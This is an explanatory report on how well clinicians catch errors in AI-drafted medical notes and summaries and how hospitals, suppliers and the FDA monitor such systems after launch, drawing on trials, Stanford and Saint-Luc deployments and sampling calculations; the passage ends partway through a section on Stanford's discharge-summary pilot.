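Clinicians catch some of the errors in AI drafts but miss many. In one trial, doctors removed 82% of a model's unsupported additions but corrected only 27% of the abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. In a simulation with AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors. Aids for reviewers have had mixed results. A thorough check can also take up much of the time the draft saved.

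### Why hospitals rely on a signature

Most hospitals that use language models for paperwork treat the output as a draft, which a clinician reads, edits and signs. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes this arrangement across the studies it covers. Cleveland Clinic also requires a physician to review every AI-drafted visit summary before it goes to a patient, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How 3 systems use AI notes to help patients*.

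Having clinicians check the model's output is convenient for hospitals and suppliers, though perhaps not for the clinicians. Doctors already sign their notes, so hospitals need no new staff or procedures, and a licensed person stays responsible for the record. Suppliers benefit because the FDA is more lenient with software whose output a professional can check.

Review can work well. *For the record* cites evidence that review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's errors usually read well.

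Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, also weakens the review. A trial registration on MedPath lists conditions that can make this bias worse, including time pressure, fatigue, difficult cases and financial incentives to work fast. It probably also gets worse when errors are rare. If one draft in 50 contains a major error, a doctor who signs 20 drafts a day will see one every two or three days, and nearly all of their checks will find no major error. In an early Mass General Brigham report on AI-drafted patient messages, a researcher named Bitterman called human review essential but warned that doctors could miss harmful errors as they come to rely on the models.

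An error that a clinician misses can spread. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Lee describes a physician who signs a scribe's note in five seconds between patients. An error in the note then passes into other parts of the record, and the next AI summary presents it as confirmed history.

Other speakers at the workshop showed that some errors are much easier to notice than others. One AI-generated text made an obvious error, repeating that a patient had no pain when lifting her leg to get on and off a scooter, a surfboard, a cruise ship and dozens of other things. In another case, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany and a patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." If a doctor signed that note, a later summary could repeat the instruction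 and still match the record.

### What doctors caught in an emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, medRxiv, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from a trial in a paediatric emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by an open model on the hospital's own hardware. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

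| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| AI drafts that clinicians edited | 48 of 58 (83%) |
| Unsupported additions that clinicians removed | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations that clinicians caught | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Final records, from both groups, with a seriously consequential discrepancy | 0 of 117 |

Clinicians missed 20 of these 44 errors. The difference between the two types is too large for chance to explain, unless the errors were heavily concentrated in a few drafts.

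This result is also the opposite of what one might expect, since inventions usually take longer to refute than misstatements. But these clinicians had just seen the child and would probably have recognised an invented symptom from memory. A wrong expansion of an abbreviation is harder to notice because it corresponds to something a colleague really wrote. In English notes, for example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulfate.

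Memory would help clinicians much less when checking a summary of a long hospital stay. A doctor who took over the ward the same morning may have to sign a summary of two weeks of care by other people, and might miss more of the invented facts than these clinicians did.

The absence of serious discrepancies is reassuring, but 58 AI-drafted records are too few to rule out a rate of about 5%. The analysis also excluded 36 of the 153 children. Families understood the documents about equally well in both groups (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10), so the AI drafts had no clear benefit for them either.

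Physicians did worse in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. The physicians hadn't seen these patients, so they couldn't rely on memory. No real patient was at risk either, and physicians may take more care when one is.

### Less editing and more errors at NYU Langone

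NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, tested a summary-writing tool built into its electronic health record before putting it into use. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 100 general medical admissions from December 2023. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are out of date as a measure of the models, but the study is still useful for what it shows about reviewers.

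Each admission had two hospital course summaries, one by the tool and one by the patient's actual clinicians. Ten resident doctors did the editing. They read the patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing who or what had written it. Small and colleagues measured their effort as

share edited = characters changed / characters in the longer version

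where "characters changed" is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original into the edited version. Eight senior doctors then compared the edited summaries in pairs, again without knowing their origin, for a total of 200 comparisons.

| Measure | Tool's summaries | Clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Average length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
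| Share edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning, by an automatic measure | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Comparisons in which the edited version was freer of false statements | 19 of 200 | 52 of 200 |

The senior doctors saw no difference in the other 129 comparisons. In 43 of the 52 comparisons where they preferred the clinicians' version on this point, they rated it only slightly better. They rated the tool's summaries as more complete, and the overall scores were about equal.

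Small and colleagues suggest automation bias as one possible reason for the extra errors. The residents weren't told which summaries came from a machine, though, so they could have deferred to it only if they recognised its style. They may instead have trusted any text that read smoothly. The tool's drafts may also have had more errors before the residents edited them. The senior doctors rated only the edited versions, so the study can't show whether the residents caught a smaller share of the errors or faced more of them.

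Some of the errors arose because the older models couldn't accept a whole record, so the tool wrote summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. The three-minute limit may also have let through more errors than doctors would miss in practice, although many doctors have less than three minutes.

### Why the number of edits doesn't measure safety

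Edit counts, which hospitals can collect automatically, don't reliably measure the quality of drafts. A doctor may make few changes because the draft was good or because they barely read it. Many edits don't mean the errors were caught, either. In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 83% of the drafts but left 45% of the known errors in place.

The size of an edit also has little to do with its importance. Correcting a dose from "5 mg" to "2.5 mg" inserts two characters, or 0.1% of a 2,000-character summary, which is about the length of the NYU tool's drafts. Reordering a paragraph for style could easily count as a 20% edit. The automatic measure of meaning isn't much better, because it compares vectors for the whole text, and changing "continued apixaban" to "stopped apixaban" would barely change the vector.

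*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 notes drafted by two suppliers' scribes and edited by 73 clinicians. It counted 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions, or about nine changes per note. The totals per note were almost identical for the two products. This doesn't mean that the products were equally accurate, because an insertion might restore an important omission or add a phrase the doctor likes.

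What matters for patients is the number of errors left after review:

errors in the final document = errors in the draft × (1 − share caught) + errors added during editing

Suppose a model makes 40 errors per 100 drafts and clinicians catch 60% of them, leaving 16. The supplier then releases a version that makes 20 errors per 100 drafts. If clinicians come to trust it and catch only 20% of them, 16 errors still remain. Clinicians would make far fewer edits, so a hospital that counted only edits would report a large improvement.

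To estimate the share of errors that clinicians catch, someone has to identify the errors in the original draft and then look for them in the signed version, as the paediatric researchers did. A hospital can also plant errors in test drafts, as long as it keeps them out of real patients' records.

### Are omissions harder to notice?

*For the record* suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing rather than correct existing text.

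There is little direct evidence, and it doesn't clearly show that omissions are harder for clinicians to catch than other errors. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. Fox and colleagues therefore think that LLM judges' weakness at finding omissions is characteristic of machines rather than of reviewing in general.

That conclusion may not extend to hospital summaries. A reply to a patient is short and appears next to the patient's question, so a physician can quickly see whether it covers everything. To find what is missing from a summary of a two-week stay, a physician has to go back to the record. The physicians were also equally poor at both tasks, so the result doesn't justify relying on them to find omissions.

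Clinicians' edits can remove facts from a draft as well as add missing ones. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, describes a South Korean study of 50 cases in which six emergency physicians wrote 300 notes themselves and edited 300 AI drafts. Judges rated the edited notes 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the same drafts before editing. The physicians may have cut details on purpose, and the edited notes still scored higher than the ones they wrote themselves (4.03).

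Missing reasoning may be the hardest error for clinicians to notice. At the National Academies workshop, Yazdany compared two treatment plans for patients with lupus, an autoimmune disease. The one written without a scribe explained why reducing steroids was the priority and what to do if the patient's facial swelling returned. The scribe's plan was mostly a list of drug changes and referrals. Every item on such a list could be correct, and a doctor checking it might not notice that the reasons were missing. Yazdany doesn't use the scribe's draft for the treatment plan, because writing the plan is part of working out what to do.

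### Which aids to review have helped?

Training clinicians to evaluate AI output isn't enough to ensure that they catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

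Physicians who received only the unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the second group was right about 62% of the time on those cases, so physicians often resisted the bad advice but also often failed to.

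The trial didn't include physicians working without AI, so part of the gap could come from losing the help of a correct recommendation rather than from being misled by a wrong one. The trial also had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the damage without preventing it.

A later trial tried to direct physicians' attention to doubtful advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained significant planted errors. Half the physicians also received two aids:

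- a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations
- an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a red, amber or green light, based on the average of three models from different families

Physicians with the aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, because the aids are cheap and don't require physicians to check everything. But the benefit could be quite small, and the trial can't show which of the two aids produced it. The lights also depend on the other models detecting the error. If all three make the same error on a case, the physician would see a green light next to bad advice, which might be worse than no light.

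Less evidence supports highlighting doubtful passages in a summary. In a small test by Bedi and colleagues, the flags made little difference to what clinicians edited. Clinicians may find it easier to act on a light for a single diagnosis than on several flags in a long document, many of them false alarms.

NYU Langone responded to its own results by linking every fact in a summary to the clinical note it came from, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Nobody has yet shown how many more errors doctors catch with these links than without them. NYU Langone's planned trial won't measure the links' effect separately, because it will compare clinicians who have the whole tool with clinicians who don't.

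Hospitals could also reduce the errors that reviewers are worst at catching. In the paediatric trial, these were errors in abbreviations. Ordinary software could leave abbreviations as the doctor wrote them, or expand only those with a single meaning on the hospital's approved list.

### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

For short messages, reviewing and editing AI drafts usually doesn't seem to cancel out the time they save. Physicians who work with Burdick, a researcher quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), say the drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Longer drafts are more of a risk, because a doctor who has to change 75% of the text might have been quicker writing it from scratch. Measured savings can be smaller than doctors' estimates. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response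 times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply at NYU and warns that reviewing and editing might offset it.

Clinical notes take longer to check. *For the record* reports that editing each AI-drafted note took an average of 4.5 minutes in a simulation. Ferreira and Rosa caution that most published estimates of efficiency come from controlled tasks, and that checking can offset the gains.

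How much time an AI draft of a hospital summary saves depends on how much of the record the doctor still reads. Suppose writing a summary by hand takes 15 minutes, ten to read the record and five to write. A doctor who still reads the record for ten minutes and then edits the draft for three, as the NYU residents did, saves two minutes. A doctor who edits for three minutes without opening the record saves 12, but is unlikely to notice that the draft omits a bleed unless they remember it.

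The real figures may be closer to the careful doctor's. In a Stanford trial of AI-drafted discharge summaries, physicians thought they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed they saved three at most (Stanford, 2026). The researchers think checking a draft felt like less effort than writing one.

Better search tools could improve this trade-off by making the record quicker to read. Participants in the Scout trial saved more than a third of their time, even with checking included. But they can't have checked every claim. Scout's outputs averaged 37 claims in the small audit at Duke. At ten seconds per claim, opening the links would take just over six minutes, about as long as participants spent on an entire case.

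## How do hospitals watch these systems after launch?

A hospital tests a system with one version of the model, one set of records and the tasks it expects. All three can change after launch, and the resulting change in performance is called drift. Hospitals can look for drift using software logs, repeat tests, samples of real output and reports from users. Stanford has published one of the fullest accounts of such monitoring, but its main error count comes from another language model. Users rate too few answers to make up for this, and a small sample can easily miss a doubling of serious errors.

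### Three layers at Stanford

ChatEHR, Stanford's system for working with a patient's record, has two parts. Seven "automations" each do one fixed task, such as finding inpatients who may be suitable for hospice care. A chat window takes any question about a patient. Shah and colleagues monitor both parts in three layers:

| Layer | What it checks | Fixed tasks | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Whether the software runs properly | Failed jobs, time-outs, response times | Response times, errors, numbers of users |
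| Performance | Whether the output is right | Tests on reference cases, clinicians' verdicts on outputs | User ratings, automatic error counts on a sample |
| Impact | Whether it makes a difference | Whether clinicians act on the output, time saved | Estimated time saved, running costs |

The first layer takes the least work because software collects nearly all of the data, but a false sentence doesn't trigger an error code. For one of its integrity checks, Stanford also has staff periodically extract the records of some reference patients again and compare them with the earlier copies. If notes are missing, the search or the record system has broken, even though the model hasn't changed. For the invented patient on apixaban, this check could show that the note about the bleed no longer reaches the model.

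Clinicians build a reference set of real cases to measure a model's performance on a fixed task. Each case includes the patient's record, the prompt and the correct answer. Staff rerun the set whenever a supplier updates or retires a model, and use the scores to choose a replacement. They also keep adding clinicians' verdicts from daily use to the set.

Those verdicts were positive for 81% of the hospice suggestions and 77.9% of the suggestions for surgical co-management, in which a medical team helps look after surgical patients. These figures measure how often clinicians agreed with a suggestion, not how many suitable patients the software missed, which would take a reference set that includes those patients. Stanford had no performance figure for the automation that finds patients for transfer to a less intensive site, because the automation was launched before Stanford was collecting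 feedback consistently.

Impact figures also need careful interpretation. Only 20% of the patients whom users confirmed as hospice candidates were then referred for inpatient hospice care. The suggestions may have been poor, but Stanford's lack of a dedicated hospice unit could also explain the low rate. The estimate of time saved by the chat window assumes ten minutes per query, so it would stay the same even if the answers got worse.

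### Counting errors in open-ended chats

Nobody can write reference answers for questions clinicians haven't asked yet, so Stanford uses GPT-4.1 to sort their queries by task and looks more closely at summarization, the most common task.

Shah and colleagues took a 10% sample of chat sessions from 9 September to 1 December 2025, which contained 719 summaries. Their checker, adapted from VeriFact, cut each summary into pieces of 500 characters and retrieved up to 200 similar pieces of the patient's record for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the record supported every relevant fact, and a second prompt sorted the failures into hallucinations and inaccuracies. They had done the same with summaries from the pilot:

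| | Pilot (July 2025) | After launch (September to December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with one unsupported claim or none | 44% | 50% |

The fall in inaccuracies is small enough to be chance, or the new users may have asked for easier summaries. Either way, there is no sign that the system got worse as it grew from 150 users to more than a thousand.

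Summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each. If those claims were spread at random, about 32% of summaries would have one or none. The actual share was 50%, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of summaries. A hospital that tracked only the average could miss an increase in the number of very bad summaries.

Scaling up from the sample gives about 7,100 summaries and 16,500 unsupported claims in twelve weeks, or around 200 claims a day. Many were probably trivial. With its second prompt, the checker also rated each summary's potential harm from 1 (none) to 5 (death), but Shah and colleagues don't publish those ratings, which would have been more useful than the totals. People who reviewed errors from the pilot mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person and misread plans, such as a lung investigation described as a heart one.

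The true error rate could be quite different, because Shah and colleagues don't report how well the checker's counts matched clinicians' own. In the small audit of Duke's Scout, an LLM judge was wrong about 11 of the 17 claims it flagged. If Stanford's checker had the same false alarm rate, the real figure would be closer to 0.8 unsupported claims per summary than 2.33, plus any the checker missed. The checker also doesn't count information the summaries left out.

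A biased checker can still be good at detecting change. If it overcounts errors by the same proportion every month, a rise in its count suggests a rise in errors. This works only while the checker stays the same, but suppliers also retire the models that checkers run on. A hospital that has to replace a checker should first run the old and new ones on the same batch of summaries. Otherwise, it won't know whether a change in the count came from the summaries or the new checker.

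### What users' ratings miss

Few people press the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each ChatEHR answer, although asking users looks like an easier way to find errors. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) analysed 74,729 interactions with a chat system at an academic medical centre between September 2025 and April 2026, and found that users had rated only 1,196 of them, or 1.6%. The paper doesn't name the system, but its authors and dates fit ChatEHR.

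After removing duplicates and incomplete entries, the researchers had 878 ratings, a third of them negative. The share of all answers that users disliked could be higher or lower, because people may be more likely to rate an answer that annoyed or impressed them. The ratings also don't represent all users equally, because residents used the system often but seldom left ratings, while registered nurses rated more than most.

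At Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, users rated a smaller share of an AI assistant's answers once it was in routine use. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the assistant, which runs an open model, Qwen3-235B, on the hospital's own hardware. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). The hospital then opened the assistant to everyone, and over the next five months 1,028 people used it and left 190 ratings, covering fewer than 1% of answers. Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and knew they were being watched.

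The pilot's comments also show that ratings track accuracy only loosely. One physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer while noting that it described an eye operation incorrectly. The surgeon's letter described moving one muscle and shortening another, but the assistant attributed both procedures to the same muscle. Another physician reported the pilot's only hallucination, a statement that the team was considering palliative care. The statement was true, but nobody had written it in the notes.

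In the American centre's cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Some physicians complained of false information and others of missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker. The physicians may have asked harder questions, or the nurse practitioners may have needed only an overview. The nurse practitioners might also have overlooked errors, which wouldn't show up in the ratings.

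Unell and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on the ratings to predict, before the language model answers, whether the user will reject the answer. Its AUROC was 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767), which means it gives a randomly chosen rejected query a higher risk score than a randomly chosen accepted one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best version of the classifier used the text of the query, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models would answer. A version using only the text scored 0.618, while one using everything except the text scored 0.715, almost as high as the best version. So the classifier has mostly learned which users tend to reject answers, and little about which questions the language model gets wrong.

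A hospital could use the scores to withhold an answer or to trigger extra checks, depending on where it sets the threshold. On 427 later queries, of which users rejected 168, the results were:

| Threshold | Queries flagged | Rejections caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 22 (13%) | 3 |
| Middle | 263 | 138 (82%) | 125 |
| Low | 415 | 167 (99%) | 248 |

The low threshold catches nearly every rejection because it flags 97% of the queries, which is almost the same as checking them all. The high threshold is accurate but flags few queries, and using it may withhold answers from the departments that are hardest to please.

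Ratings are more useful for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. In Brussels, one complaint that the assistant never mentioned pathology results revealed that the hospital's software had indexed reports wrongly, a fault that could affect every patient with a biopsy. Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals can't rely on ratings alone and suggest reviewing a systematic sample of conversations.

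### How many notes does someone have to read?

Reviewers could check 300 randomly chosen notes and find no serious errors even if about 1% of all notes contained one. If the true share were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. A hospital that produces 10,000 notes a month could therefore have about 100 with a serious error despite this result. In general, finding no errors in n randomly chosen notes rules out error rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence.

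Detecting a change takes far more notes. To compare two periods with error rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula is

notes per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 2% to 4%, this is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 notes in each period. Smaller changes are much harder to detect:

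| Rise in the rate of serious errors | Notes to review in each period |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | About 3,820 |
| 2% to 4% | About 1,140 |
| 2% to 6% | About 370 |
| 2% to 10% | About 135 |

Reviewing 1,140 notes at ten minutes each takes 190 hours. A hospital that already knows its normal rate precisely from a large study at launch would need only about 480 notes to detect the same rise, which is a good reason to measure the baseline carefully.

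Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a system that never changes still has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of triggering at least one in a year. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes treating monitoring as a series of formal hypothesis tests, so that decisions to intervene are based on evidence rather than someone's impression. It lists the shortage of labelled cases as an unsolved problem.

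The shortage is worse for small groups of patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing medical AI, warns that overall accuracy can hold steady while a system does badly for some ethnic groups. To detect a rise from 2% to 4% in each of five groups, a hospital would need 1,140 notes from each group.

An automatic checker can make the reviewers' time go further. Suppose it flags 1,000 of a month's 10,000 notes. Reviewers read 200 of the flagged notes and find serious errors in 24 (12%), then read 300 of the unflagged ones and find three (1%). The estimated total is

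1,000 × 12% + 9,000 × 1% = 120 + 90 = 210 notes, or 2.1%

Reviewers who read only flagged notes would have missed the estimated 90 notes with errors that the checker did not flag. That figure is the least certain part of the overall estimate because it is based on only three errors, each counted as 30 notes.

Hospitals can also get larger samples by pooling results from several tools. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues for monitoring each of a model's capabilities, such as summarising, across all the tasks that depend on it. If five tools use the same model to write summaries, 230 notes from each would make a sample of 1,150. Pooling should work well for detecting a fault in the shared model, but it would dilute the effect of a fault in one tool's search. The paper also recommends making one person accountable for finding the cause of any decline, which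 the pooled figure wouldn't show.

### When the supplier changes the model

Drift can come from changes in the patients, the records, the way people use the system, or the underlying language model. The hospital may not know when the model changes, because a scribe company often rents it from another firm and either company can make changes without notice. Fox and colleagues couldn't find out which version of any scribe they were testing.

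A reference set also helps here if the hospital runs it on a schedule rather than waiting for the supplier to announce a change. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the consultancy's 2024 proposal to the FDA to repeat a performance test every night in case a cloud supplier had changed the model.

Rerunning the same cases can detect smaller changes in performance than comparing two samples of new notes, because the cases don't get harder or easier. Suppose a model failed 20 of 300 reference cases last month and fails 32 tonight. If those counts came from two separate samples, the difference could well be due to chance. But if the model now passes four of the cases it failed last month and fails 16 that it passed, then 16 of the 20 changed results got worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven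 would occur only about 1% of the time.

Models can also answer the same prompt differently from one night to the next. The hospital should first run the set several times on a version it knows hasn't changed, to see how many cases get different answers anyway.

Reference cases become outdated, so they can't reveal a problem with a new note template or a drug that came into use last month. Staff may also tune their prompts until the system passes those cases and no others. Hospitals therefore still need to check live samples.

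Hospitals that run their own models can avoid silent updates. Saint-Luc records which model version produced each answer. Before an update, staff test the new model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on the hospital's own standard tasks. A group of physicians then uses it with real patients for a fixed period, after which the hospital releases it to everyone or rejects it. The physician trial matters most because a model can pass an exam and still misread a chart. But the trial depends on physicians noticing errors, and a handful of them would struggle to notice the error rate rising from 2% to 4%.

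The way people use a model can change after launch, even when the hospital runs it in-house. During the Brussels pilot, users asked for possible diagnoses in 25% of conversations. In routine use, clinical decision support of any kind made up only 11%, while note writing rose from 15% to 21%. An error rate from the pilot would therefore have reflected a different mix of tasks from routine use. Sorting queries by task, as Stanford does, can help track these changes, although the clinicians who checked the sorting agreed with it only about 70% of the time.

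When a hospital doesn't control a product, it has to rely more on its contract with the vendor. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate advance notice of updates and "version pinning", which keeps a named version in place until the customer agrees to change it. Hospitals could ask scribe companies for the same. American hospitals have more reason to do so now that HTI-5 is ending the federal requirement to keep model cards up to date.

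### Reporting errors across hospitals

Some errors are too rare for any one hospital to find by sampling. If a scribe makes a potentially fatal error in one note in 10,000, a random sample of 300 notes has about a 3% chance of including one. A hundred hospitals that each produce 100,000 notes a year would together have about 1,000 such errors a year. If staff reported even a few dozen of them to one place, someone could spot the pattern.

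In August 2026, ECRI, an American non-profit for patient safety, explicitly opened its reporting service for medical device problems to errors involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The service is free and confidential, and has run since 1972. Staff can also report near misses. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. If it identifies a safety risk, it sends hazard reports to those affected, including manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. According to ECRI, healthcare has no central system for tracking how often AI tools produce misleading output or how often that output reaches a patient.

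ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The last figure may be the most worrying, because hospitals rely on these people to know about such errors. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and covers many kinds of AI, so its results can't be used to estimate an error rate for language models.

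Reports can't be used to calculate an error rate either, because nobody knows how many notes the reporting hospitals produced or how many errors went unreported. An increase in reports might only mean that staff had become more alert. Somebody also has to recognise that the software made the error. If an AI scribe wrongly writes "continue tacrolimus" and a doctor signs the note, a later investigator may see only a doctor's mistake. A log of the original drafts would show whether the error came from the software.

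### Who should monitor the underlying model?

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and it doesn't address whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what it discusses. Comments closed on 19 October.

The paper grades each function of a device on two scales, how far the software directs or takes action, from giving background information to acting alone, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives the FDA's examples: suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though both are only advice. The FDA might want more evidence for functions with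 higher risk.

Before launch, that evidence would come from benchmark tests of the finished product and then, where necessary, from trials in more realistic conditions. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on real cases but clinicians don't see its output. After launch, Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists three possible forms of monitoring:

- repeating the benchmark tests at intervals
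- having clinicians review samples of real output
- watching for signs that performance is declining

These are close to what Stanford already does. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the supervising. Stanford uses AI this way too, with the uncertainties described above.

The most consequential idea is for the FDA to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get such devices approved and would gain from a lighter process, argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a system at one moment. That is true, and monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study could predict.

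But patients bear the risk while the evidence is being collected. If a tool writes 1,000 notes a day and its rate of serious errors doubles from 2% to 4%, it would write about 600 extra notes with serious errors between monthly checks. Even then, reviewers would notice the increase only if they had read enough notes. The trade makes more sense for errors that are easy to spot and reverse than for rare, severe ones. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

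The FDA's discussion paper puts the main responsibility for the underlying model on the device manufacturer. The manufacturer must evaluate the finished device even if it is built on another firm's general-purpose model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* notes that monitoring may have to cover that general-purpose model as well as the manufacturer's own. This is difficult because the manufacturer may not control the general-purpose model or know when it changes. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls would let manufacturers detect and respond to updates.

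It also suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily submit a confidential file to the FDA. The file could describe the training data, known failures in healthcare and any commitment to announce updates, and device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. The developers whose information device makers most need also seem the least likely to submit a file.

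Holding the manufacturer responsible makes sense because the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another, depending on the prompt, the search and the interface. But this is of limited use if the manufacturer lacks information about the model. In November 2024, the FDA's advisers agreed that monitoring could be particularly important for devices whose underlying model is poorly documented.

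Industry groups have resisted new requirements for monitoring AI devices. In comments to the FDA reported by MedTech Dive, the trade group AdvaMed warned against duplicating existing rules, and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after launch. That argument is weak for language models. A locked model can still receive new kinds of notes from new kinds of users, as the changing mix of work in Brussels suggests, and a device maker can't promise that a rented model is locked. The American Hospital Association, however, argues that current regulation leaves gaps in monitoring after launch, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

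None of this will be binding soon. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, as it did after a similar discussion paper in 2019. The current paper doesn't settle which functions count as medical devices, so many AI scribes and summary tools may remain outside any rules that follow.

Saint-Luc, by contrast, had to notify the Belgian regulator of its assistant as an in-house medical device. European rules allow a hospital to build and use its own device if it meets requirements for safety, performance and quality management. Because the hospital is both the manufacturer and the user, and also runs the model, it has the information it needs to monitor the device against these requirements.

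## What happened when hospitals used these systems with safeguards in place?

Clinicians used many of the drafts and some felt less burned out, but no study has yet shown that patients did better. In a randomised trial with 9,347 patients in Kenya, notes were better, but there was no clear change in how often treatment failed. Error rates from hospital use vary widely. Physicians at Stanford reported hallucinations in 2% of the summaries they reviewed, while software at Mount Sinai flagged about 12% of the claims in another product's summaries.

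### Stanford's discharge summaries

In August 2025, physicians on one inpatient unit at Stanford began receiving hospital course summaries from MedAgentBrief, a workflow that goes through a patient's notes one by one and ends with a pass to remove unsupported claims. According to Grolleau and colleagues, the model tags each statement with its source note as it writes, and a later step links the tags to the notes so they can serve as citations. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every night the system wrote a new draft for each patient and emailed it to the physician, who could edit or ignore it.

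Over ten weeks, the system wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, or about three per patient. The unit's 11 physicians used AI text in 219 of the discharge summaries (57%). They also returned feedback on 100 drafts, judging what would happen if nobody edited them:

| Physicians' verdict | Drafts (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Contained an omission | 25 |
| Contained an inaccuracy | 20 |
| Contained a hallucination | 2 |
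| No potential for harm | 88 |
| Mild harm possible but unlikely | 9 |
| Mild harm likely or extremely likely | 2 |
| Moderate harm likely | 1 |
| Severe harm | 0 |

The mix of errors fits the design, because the final pass can remove claims but can't restore missing facts.

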